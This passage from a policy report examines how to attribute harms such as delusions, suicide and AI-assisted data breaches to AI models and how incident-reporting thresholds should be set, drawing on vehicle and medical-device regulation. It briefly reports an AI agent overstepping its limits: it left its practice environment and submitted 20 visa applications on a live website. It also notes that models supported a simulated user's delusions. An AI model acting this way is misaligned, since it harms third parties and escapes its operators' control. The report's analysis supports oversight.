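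The PRR of 3 is only a signal, because publicity can create it. If half of the 30 people wrote in after seeing a television programme about this chatbot, the PRR without their reports would be 1.6. The PRR also depends on complaints unrelated to delusions. If the company fixed its billing system and 100 billing complaints disappeared, delusions would make up 30 of the remaining 100 reports and the PRR would double to 6, although nobody's health had changed.

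Public data on chatbots are not yet good enough for this method. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts from an online survey. All participants had come forward to report harm to someone's mental health, so there was no pool of ordinary complaints to compare their accounts with. The paper calls its findings "preliminary signal detection" and does not treat them as evidence of causality. News reports are also unreliable for counting cases because several can cover the same one. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 articles that described only 36 different cases, so counting articles would nearly double the total.

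### Before and after a change

When a provider releases a model, removes a feature or has an outage, an investigator can compare the rate of harm before and after. Suppose a country's hospitals treat 1,000 people a week for self-harm before a release and 1,040 after it. In a similar country where the product isn't available, the number rises from 500 to 510, or 2%. If the first country's number would also have risen by 2% without the release, to 1,020, the excess is 20 people a week.

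The excess can be attributed to the release only if nothing else raised the suicide rate in the first country at that time. An exam season or a celebrity's suicide could produce the same jump. The effect of a short-lived change may also be too small to detect. About 1,200 of ChatGPT's present users would be expected to die by suicide in any four days, so a faulty update that ran for that long would have to raise the rate by around 6% to stand out from chance.

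The best example so far measures what people write. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, collected 30 occasions on which a company withdrew or changed an AI companion, and analysed Reddit posts around 19 of them. They used an interrupted time series, which in simplified form is:

expected level = baseline + earlier trend + changes in control forums + jump at the event + change in trend after it.

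The control forums covered films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, and were used to detect shifts in mood unrelated to the companions. Across the events, posts expressing anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts became more common as soon as the change took effect. Suicidal expression rose more when users lost access to the companion or to an important part of the relationship.

These results deserve some caution. Except for shutdowns and complete losses of access, the researchers included an event only if users' negative reaction was documented, which makes a rise in distress more likely to appear. The mix of people posting may also have changed, since contented users have little reason to visit a forum on the day their companion disappears. Finally, the researchers classified the posts with software that was about 90% accurate in earlier tests.

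The study also makes outages harder to use as evidence. If self-harm rose while a chatbot was down, the chatbot might have been protecting people, or they might have become dependent on it. A fall in self-harm would be easier to interpret, but few outages last long enough to show one. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Such harm would change the trend gradually, which is much harder to tie to a date than a sudden jump.

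### Staggered rollouts and randomised product tests

A coincidence is less plausible if harm rises in each place when a release arrives there. Suppose a provider launches a voice feature in five countries in five different months, and in each country reported fraud losses make their biggest jump in the month of the launch. If each jump had a one-in-five chance of falling in that month anyway, and the countries were independent, the chance of all five doing so would be 1 in 3,125. But providers choose the order of their launches, and a company that launches first wherever demand is growing fastest may be following the same trends as the fraudsters.

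Randomisation removes that problem, and providers routinely show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. But suicide is so rare that even these tests are too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in suicides, a provider would need about 18 million users in each group for a year. For a 1% rise, it would need about 1.75 billion in each group, more people than use ChatGPT.

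Measuring a more common outcome is more practical. By OpenAI's estimate, about 1,500 of every million users have a conversation flagged for suicidal planning in a given week. A one-week test with a million users on each version would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a 10% rise from the old version to the new one. However, flagged conversations are only a stand-in for harm. A version that people feel safer confiding in would raise the number of flags and might save lives.

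OpenAI already measures its models' replies in a similar way. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 in 2025 reduced unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers, although the experts who rated such answers agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. These comparisons are good evidence that the replies improved. OpenAI did not report whether fewer users came to harm. (It also would be hard to justify deliberately giving half of a vulnerable group a version that the company already believes is worse.)

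### Bradford Hill's considerations

No single method is likely to settle the matter, so somebody has to judge the evidence as a whole. In 1965 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. The table applies them to the claim that chatbots make delusions worse.

| Consideration | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Strength: is the relative risk large? | Unknown |
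| Consistency: do different studies find it? | Danish medical records, a survey and press reports all contain cases, but none had a proper comparison group |
| Specificity: does the exposure go with one particular harm? | No; chatbots do many things and delusions have many causes |
| Timing: did the exposure come first? | In some cases, though many users were already ill |
| Dose: does more exposure bring more harm? | Heavier users tend to do worse, but illness may be why they use it more |
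| Plausibility: is there a likely mechanism? | Yes; in scripted tests many models supported a simulated user's delusion |
| Coherence: does it fit what is already known? | Fairly well; agreement from other people can also strengthen a delusion |
| Experiment: does removing the exposure help? | Nobody has tested this properly in patients |
| Analogy: do similar things cause similar harm? | Yes; two people who live together can come to share a delusion |

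Hill did not intend the list as a checklist, and adding up the answers would be a mistake. Timing is essential, because a cause can't come after its effect, but a true claim can fail several of the other criteria. Strength is the criterion most likely to mislead here. A relative risk of 1.05 would mean 5,400 extra suicides a year among 1.2 billion users, yet it looks trivial beside the lung cancer risk of smokers, which was around ten times that of non-smokers.

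On this evidence, a report could reasonably call the effect on delusions plausible and worth studying, but not give a number of people harmed.

### Japan's October breaches

Attribution is harder still when criminals choose how to use the model. In *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission published the number of reports it had received of personal data leaking through unauthorised access:

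| Month in 2026 | Reports |
|---|---|
| April | 166 |
| May | 163 |
| June | 185 |
| July | 212 |
| August | 235 |
| September | 303 |
| 1–16 October | 830 |

That is about 52 reports a day in October and 10 a day in September. *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (ScanNetSecurity, 2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office thinks attackers probably used AI to survey and break into their targets. In an interview published on 6 October, the technology chief of the security firm LAC said he thought the cluster of announcements in late September mostly reflected when companies finished investigating and went public (Yoshikawa, 2026, *不正アクセスなぜ急増 原因はAIか、それとも…… 専門家の見解は*). He also knew of no public evidence that attackers had used AI agents or GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in those cases. He spoke before most of the October reports arrived, so the two views don't necessarily conflict.

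An investigator would first need to know whether attacks had increased, or only reports of them. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026), but they may discover it months after the intrusion. On 6 October a minister warned the public about the leaks, and three days later the government sent businesses an alert. Both probably led some companies to check their systems and find old intrusions. One attack can also produce many reports. *Double Trouble* points out that a breach at a cloud provider may affect all its customers, and the Commission notes that a contractor and its client may both report the same event.

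Other gaps lower the count. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms. The October counts are also preliminary, and the number of people affected was still unknown in 197 of the 830 reports.

The next table shows how much the number could shrink as we narrow it from all reports to one model. The first two rows come from the Commission's figures, and the rest are invented.

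| Step | Reports or attacks left |
|---|---|
| Reports received on 1–16 October | 830 |
| After subtracting the 162 expected at September's daily rate | 668 |
| After removing 200 duplicate reports of the same attacks | 468 |
| After removing 150 older intrusions that companies found because of the alerts | 318 |
| Attacks in which investigators found evidence of AI use (40%) | 127 |
| Attacks they could trace to one particular model (a quarter of those) | 32 |

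The 32 would be attacks in which criminals used that model, including some that would have succeeded without it. The true number of attacks using the model could also be well above 32, since attackers often leave no trace of which model they used.

Account records or traces in the attackers' code could identify the model, but no provider would have logs if the attackers ran an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 on their own machines. A rise in attacks soon after such a model's release would be some evidence that it was involved, but other models and newly published security flaws may have appeared in the same weeks. Comparing countries would also help. Britain's cyber agency also reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, which makes an explanation specific to Japan less likely but doesn't point to any one model. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify the trend in cyberattacks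 and could not, partly because attackers do not declare themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

"AI probably contributed to the rise" is thus a fair reading of the Japanese evidence. Naming a model would be a guess.

### When many small harms are one incident

Reporting forms require dates, victims and a chain of events, and a slightly higher rate of self-harm across many people has none of these in the usual sense. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents, so it also excludes this kind of harm. The EU's Code of Practice lets a provider combine similar incidents in one report but doesn't specify how similar they must be. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count such harm.

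A workable rule is to count harms together when one identifiable fault produced them. Suppose that from 3 to 19 October a chatbot tells people in one EU country that they need a passport to vote, when any identity card will do. The logs show that 400,000 people received this answer. If 1% of them stayed at home because of it, 4,000 people lost their vote, though nobody can name them. The incident has one cause, a start date and an end date. The provider can describe the chain of events and give an estimate where the form asks for victims. (Whether a wrong answer breaches a law that protects fundamental rights is a separate problem, and the provider might well have a good argument that it does not.)

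The rule also applies across deployers. If the same fault reaches users through an insurer's app and a bank's app, it is still one incident for the model's provider. Two unrelated faults that both lead to self-harm are two incidents, even if they occur in the same week.

A company can manipulate the count in either direction. It may keep each harm below the legal threshold by splitting one fault into 4,000 tiny harms, or it can hide an increase in complaints by treating two years of them as a single "ongoing" incident. Allmendinger and colleagues counted each harmful event or continuing episode, together with any later lawsuits, as one incident. That avoids duplicates in a database, but a regulator would also want the running total in each update.

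If self-harm among users rises slowly over several versions of a model, there may be no fault to find and any start date would be arbitrary, so an incident report is the wrong document to use.

### Periodic aggregate reports

Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys of how common a harm is, and data from providers, when the harm is too widespread, private or diffuse for individual reports. Drug manufacturers already give regulators similar data in periodic safety reports, which include both the number of suspected reactions and an estimate of how many people took the drug.

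Other kinds of company disclosure don't fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues found that US securities filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people rely on or to democratic processes. They attribute the difference to societal harm falling on everyone, so that no single victim can make the company pay for it and investors have little reason to care.

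A periodic report on a general-purpose model could use the question format that Mengesha and colleagues propose, which specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. For example: among conversations in which users in France mention suicide, in how many per month does the model fail to suggest help? The report should then include:

- the number of users and of relevant conversations, by country and age group where the provider knows them
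- the number of bad responses, with an estimate of how many the detection software missed or wrongly flagged
- complaints and suspected injuries, with duplicates removed
- the dates of new versions, changes to safeguards and outages
- results of randomised product tests that measured the same outcomes

The figures should be at least monthly. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their yearly comparison can't detect a spike that reverses within the year, and a bad update may last only a few days. The dates and the breakdown by country would let outside researchers compare the reports with hospital and police statistics, which the provider doesn't have.

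Definitions must also stay the same. When OpenAI published its measurements in 2025, it warned that later ones might not be comparable because its methods would change. A provider that improves its detection software could run the old and new versions side by side for three months and report both sets of results. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether a fall from 0.15% to 0.10% meant that fewer users were in danger or that the new software flagged fewer of them.

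## Deciding how strong a link should trigger a report

Periodic totals are the right way to report harm that nobody can trace to one person. For a single death or injury, lawmakers still have to decide how sure a provider must be that its model contributed before it has to file a report. If they require proof, the regulator will learn of the harm late or never, but if they require only that somebody had used the model, the important reports will be hard to find among the coincidences. Regulators of cars and medical devices made this choice years ago, and their experience gives some idea of the problems each option causes.

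### Four triggers

| Trigger | Working example | Result in the stroke case |
|---|---|---|
| Established cause | US carmakers' duty to report a safety-related defect | Probably no report, because nobody can prove what she would otherwise have done |
| Reasonable likelihood | The EU's Code of Practice | A report once staff have read the conversation |
| "May have caused or contributed" | US rules on medical devices | A report soon after the family complains |
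| Involvement | US order on crashes with automated driving | A report, and another for every other user who has a stroke |

Under the strictest design, a company reports only what it has established. The carmakers' duty is the closest existing example, although it concerns a fault in the product rather than the cause of a single crash. Such reports should be reliable, because the company investigates before it files. But the company also decides when it knows enough to report. Wei and Heim cite a study of defect investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in which manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave misleading answers. One manufacturer later voluntarily recalled its product for the exact problems NHTSA had identified.

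An older early-warning rule has a similar weakness, since it requires manufacturers to report a death only if somebody has already alleged a defect. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the rule's quarterly reports came too late for a prompt investigation and did not show which cars had automated driving.

The EU's Code requires a report when there is only a reasonable suspicion of a link, so the regulator can hear about a case while the evidence is fresh. But the provider still has to judge the cause, and two careful providers could disagree about the same conversation. It is probably too early to know how many cases the Code misses.

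The American device rules set a lower bar. The current rule, eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, gives a manufacturer 30 days to report once it has information that "reasonably suggests" its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The Code of Federal Regulations (2002) defined causing or contributing to include cases where the device "may have been a factor", even through user error. Under such a rule, a chatbot provider could not decline to report on the grounds that the woman had left her heart condition out of her question.

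The duty clearly produces reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the central database of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, because the law requires them to. But a single report proves little about whether the device caused the injury, and the total includes injuries caused by patients' illnesses as well as by devices. The system can also miss an injury that nobody connects with the device, because the manufacturer then has no information suggesting a link.

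### What the crash order gained and missed

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is an involvement trigger, so it requires reports regardless of fault. It covers cars that drive themselves and cars whose software steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. If the software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, the company has five days to report a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The five days begin even if the company has received only an unverified allegation.

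NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to spare companies "subjective judgment calls" about what to report. NHTSA accepts unverified reports because checking them first would take time, and evidence disappears in the meantime. The reports on driver-assistance software have informed many investigations.

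NHTSA expects about 110 companies to file 9,574 reports a year, including updates. At roughly two hours each, the reports would take 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the previous version. Part of the reduction came from dropping duplicate reports of the same crash, which had added little and sometimes confused the agency. NHTSA also extended the deadline from one day to five. Companies had kept staff on call at weekends to meet the old deadline, but the agency often did not follow up for several days. A deadline much shorter than the regulator's response time seems to achieve very little.

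The order still misses crashes, because a company can report only what it hears about. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance software. Ford learned of one two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when federal investigators called. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both and found NHTSA's crash data "likely not comprehensive". The NTSB recommends that new cars with such software notify the manufacturer automatically. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to be required to detect crashes if they are technically able to. NHTSA kept its definition, which already counts information from any source.

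Comparisons between companies are unreliable too. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes because it learns of more. Companies do not have to supply mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. They must pass on certain new information they receive, but need not look for it. They can also ask NHTSA to keep the written account of a crash confidential, and Consumer Reports objects that this is often the part that explains what happened.

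### Why a chatbot needs a narrower trigger

Involvement is a sensible trigger for cars because the software was controlling the vehicle seconds before the impact. For a chatbot with 850 million weekly users, of whom one in a thousand dies each year, the same trigger would produce 850,000 reports a year, nearly all about deaths unrelated to the chatbot. At two hours per report, that is 1.7 million hours a year, almost ninety times the hours required by NHTSA's whole programme.

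The content of a conversation is a better filter than a time limit, since a conversation can affect somebody months later. A rule could require a provider to report when one of the listed harms occurs and the conversation dealt with the act, treatment or danger that led to it. Both conditions are questions of fact, so nobody has to decide whether the model changed the outcome. In the earlier invented example, each of the 10,800 suicides a year with a disturbing transcript would require a report, which is about as many reports as NHTSA handles.

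Any such wording will have gaps. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting. Companies then did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

For agents, involvement alone is a good trigger for a report, because when an agent breaks into a company, its log normally contains the commands it used.

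### A rule for doubtful cases

No list will cover every case, so the provider also needs a way to decide under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that the model contributed to the harm, *N* the loss from a needless report and *M* the loss from missing a real case. *N* includes staff time at the company and the regulator, and any unfair publicity. *M* includes harm to people whom the same fault affects later.

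If the provider files, it wastes *N* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*N*. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *pM*. Filing is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*N* is less than *pM*, which means when

*p* > *N* / (*N* + *M*).

If a needless report and a missed one cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a needless report costs €5,000 and a missed one costs €95,000, the threshold is 5,000/(5,000 + 95,000), or 5%.

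The stroke case shows how to estimate *p*. Suppose the investigator gives a 95% chance that the woman read the answer, 50% that it then influenced her decision, 90% that she stopped the tablets and 70% that stopping them contributed to the stroke. Each figure assumes that the earlier links hold, so the investigator can multiply the four figures to get a *p* of about 30%.

| Case | Probability of a causal link | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 5% |
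|---|---|---|---|
| The stroke | 30% | Do not file | File |
| One pensioner's loss in the Danish fraud | 38% (15 of 40) | Do not file | File |
| One burst appendix | At least 13% | Do not file on this figure | File |
| Death of a user who had asked only for recipes | 0.01% (invented) | Do not file | Do not file |
| Break-in by an agent, with the commands in its log | Nearly 100% | File | File |

If a missed report were only as bad as a needless one, the regulator would receive none of the difficult cases. The lower threshold includes them but still excludes the recipe case, which would be worth filing only if a missed report were about 10,000 times as bad as a needless one.

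The result also depends on the causal test. The 38% comes from asking how many pensioners would still have paid if the letter had been clumsier. Under the NESS test, the model's letters contributed to all forty losses, and the provider would file at either threshold.

Grouping the harms can matter more than the threshold. At a 5% threshold, the provider would file 230 separate reports about burst appendixes, and at 50% it might file none. One report about the pattern makes more sense. Chance alone typically moves a count of 200 by about 14, so if 200 was the right number to expect, the excess of 30 is probably real, and a single report could pass even the 50% threshold.

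People can't reliably tell a 4% chance from a 7% chance, so providers should treat the formula as a rough guide. In practice, a 50% threshold means reporting when they think the model contributed, while a 5% threshold means reporting unless they can nearly rule that out. The 5% threshold suits a death or serious injury when the fault may still be present, because a product with a billion users can quickly cause the same harm again. Once the regulator knows about a fault and the provider has fixed it, another report of the same kind is much less useful, so the threshold can rise.

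### Fear of blame and defensive filing

The formula assumes that whoever decides counts everybody's costs, but a company will mostly count its own. Suppose a needless report would cost a provider €200,000 in legal fees and bad publicity, while a missed one would cost it €50,000, because other people bear most of the harm. The provider's private threshold would then be 200,000/250,000, or 80%.

An expected fine of €3.75 million for each missed report would lower the provider's threshold to 5%. If the regulator discovers only one missed report in ten, the actual fine has to be €37.5 million. Penalties under the crash order can reach that scale, with maximums of $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series. But an expected fine of €40 million would lower the threshold to about 0.5%, and the provider would file almost anything to protect itself. The regulator would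 then have to spend time reading these defensive filings.

Making honest reports cheaper avoids that problem. If legal protection reduced the provider's cost of a needless report from €200,000 to €10,000, its threshold would fall from 80% to 17% without any fine. The device rules offer a modest form of this protection. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *When I submit a report* (2013), a report is "not necessarily an admission" that the device caused the event. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain their reports. They also note that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which a larger fine could make worse.

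GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Such protection should cover the act of reporting but leave victims free to sue over the harm, because otherwise a provider could escape liability simply by reporting.

Privacy is a harder objection, because a low threshold sends a regulator intimate conversations from many people whom the model never harmed. A first report can avoid most of this exposure by describing the relevant exchange in a sentence, while the provider keeps the transcript under an order to preserve it.

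### Near misses

The strongest reason to set a low threshold is that serious harm is rare, and waiting for it means ignoring many warnings. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

Regulators disagree about whether to require reports of near misses. The device rules cover some near misses, requiring a manufacturer to report a harmless malfunction if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. NHTSA refused to add near misses to its crash-reporting order because of the extra work. GovAI wants mandatory near-miss reports for the most capable AI models.

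Wei and Heim find that near-miss systems are usually voluntary, and that researchers agree companies should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA does not regulate airlines, and regulators mostly cannot use the reports in enforcement. American railways copied the model, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, so a voluntary scheme for them could easily have similarly low participation.

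Mandatory reporting seems right when an agent gets outside its permitted environment, because such cases should be few enough to report one by one and the developer usually holds the log. For example, an Anthropic model turned to a live website when its practice form failed to load, and submitted 20 visa applications. Hoefer reports that the State Department said its systems were never compromised, so the harm was slight, but the same behavior could do much more harm on another site.

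The same rule would be unworkable for conversations. If every dangerous answer that hurt nobody counted as a near miss, one chatbot could produce millions in a year. The regulator would learn more from monthly totals and a small sample of examples than from a report on each.

### What a regulator can read

A low threshold helps only if somebody examines the reports. In an invented example, a 50% threshold produces 100 reports a year, 70 of them about harm the model did contribute to. A 5% threshold produces 1,000 reports, 200 of them about such harm. A regulator that can investigate 250 reports a year would find all 70 cases under the 50% threshold. Under the 5% threshold, it would find about 50 if it picked reports at random, and up to 200 if it picked well. Without a good way of choosing which reports to investigate, the regulator would find fewer cases under the lower threshold.

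Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated this problem in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*. The simulated supervisor receives about 42 reports a month: 25 from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. It can handle half the work. For each of four policies, they ran 100 simulations of 15 months and scored the potential damage behind the reports the supervisor examined.

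| Policy | Average potential damage per examined report |
|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 181 |
| At random | 205 |
| Highest priority first | 559 |
| Priority, balanced across kinds of risk | 458 |

Priority depended on the possible damage and on how easily people could run into the problem. Ranking reports this way roughly tripled the damage score, but each chosen report took about 30% more work.

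The simulation then let people respond to how the supervisor treated them. Experts, whose reports usually ranked high, reported more. Ordinary users saw their reports ignored and sent fewer, and some of the everyday problems they had been reporting came back. This matters for general-purpose models because users and their families may be the only people who notice a widespread, low-level harm.

The size of these effects depends on the assumptions. Cebrian and colleagues assumed that expert reports had higher typical damage, so a priority rule would be expected to favour them. They also tested the method on 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations, but they measured damage with software that detects toxic language, so a polite but wrong answer about blood-thinning tablets would score close to zero.

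A regulator could rank reports by the probability of a causal link, the severity of the harm and the number of people still exposed to the fault. It should also spend perhaps a tenth of its time reviewing a random sample of low-ranked reports from the public, to find what the ranking misses.

The Carnegie report on SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also calls on the state to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Because the threshold for many cases is more than 50 victims, California is currently more likely to receive too few reports than too many.

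### A report in stages

A provider could file a short report about its model's involvement and add the causal judgment later, though most of this dispute assumes that it must either make a causal finding or stay silent. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty of this kind for severe AI incidents, and NHTSA's order already works in a similar way. NHTSA expects updates for only 9% of the driver-assistance crashes and 4% of the self-driving crashes that companies report within five days. Updates about chatbots would be much more common, because the first report would not settle whether the model caused the harm.

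Each later entry needs a grade, which is the investigator's view of how likely the link is, and a level of confidence, which describes how far new evidence could move that grade. An investigator can grade a link "possible" with high confidence after a thorough search finds evenly balanced evidence, or with low confidence if nobody has interviewed the main witness.

The example below continues the stroke case, with further invented details. The family complained on 8 July, and the provider filed two days later.

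| | First report, 10 July | Update, 7 August | Update, 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Yes; high confidence (insurer's log and her phone) | No change | No change |
| Harm | Stroke on 14 June; high confidence (hospital record) | No change | No change |
| Did the answer influence her decision? | Not yet graded | Possible; low confidence (her sister cannot recall their call) | Probable; medium confidence (her sister now recalls her saying the chatbot had approved it) |
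| Did stopping the tablets contribute to the stroke? | Not yet graded | Probable; medium confidence (neurologist's opinion) | No change |
| Overall link | Suspected; the answer concerned the tablets she apparently stopped | Possible; about 30%, range 15–48% | Probable; about 54% |
| Explanation | Unknown | Insurer's instruction to keep replies short under test | Unsafe answer in 58 of 200 test runs with the instruction and 6 of 200 without it; medium confidence (model version inferred) |
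| Action | Records preserved; insurer warned | Temporary warning added to answers about medicines | Instruction removed; search for other affected customers under way |

The range in the August column comes from letting the answer's influence on her decision vary between 25% and 80%. In September, the sister's recollection raised that figure to 90%, and the overall estimate passed 50% for the first time. A provider with a 50% threshold would have filed a report eight weeks after the complaint, and the insurer's customers might have kept getting the same advice all summer.

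New information can also lower the grade. If the sister had remembered the woman saying on 3 June that she would stop the tablets whatever anyone told her, the link would have become "unlikely" and the provider could have closed the case. The regulator should keep such a report on file but leave it out of any published count of harms, because a provider that sees its withdrawn suspicions published there will wait longer before reporting the next one.
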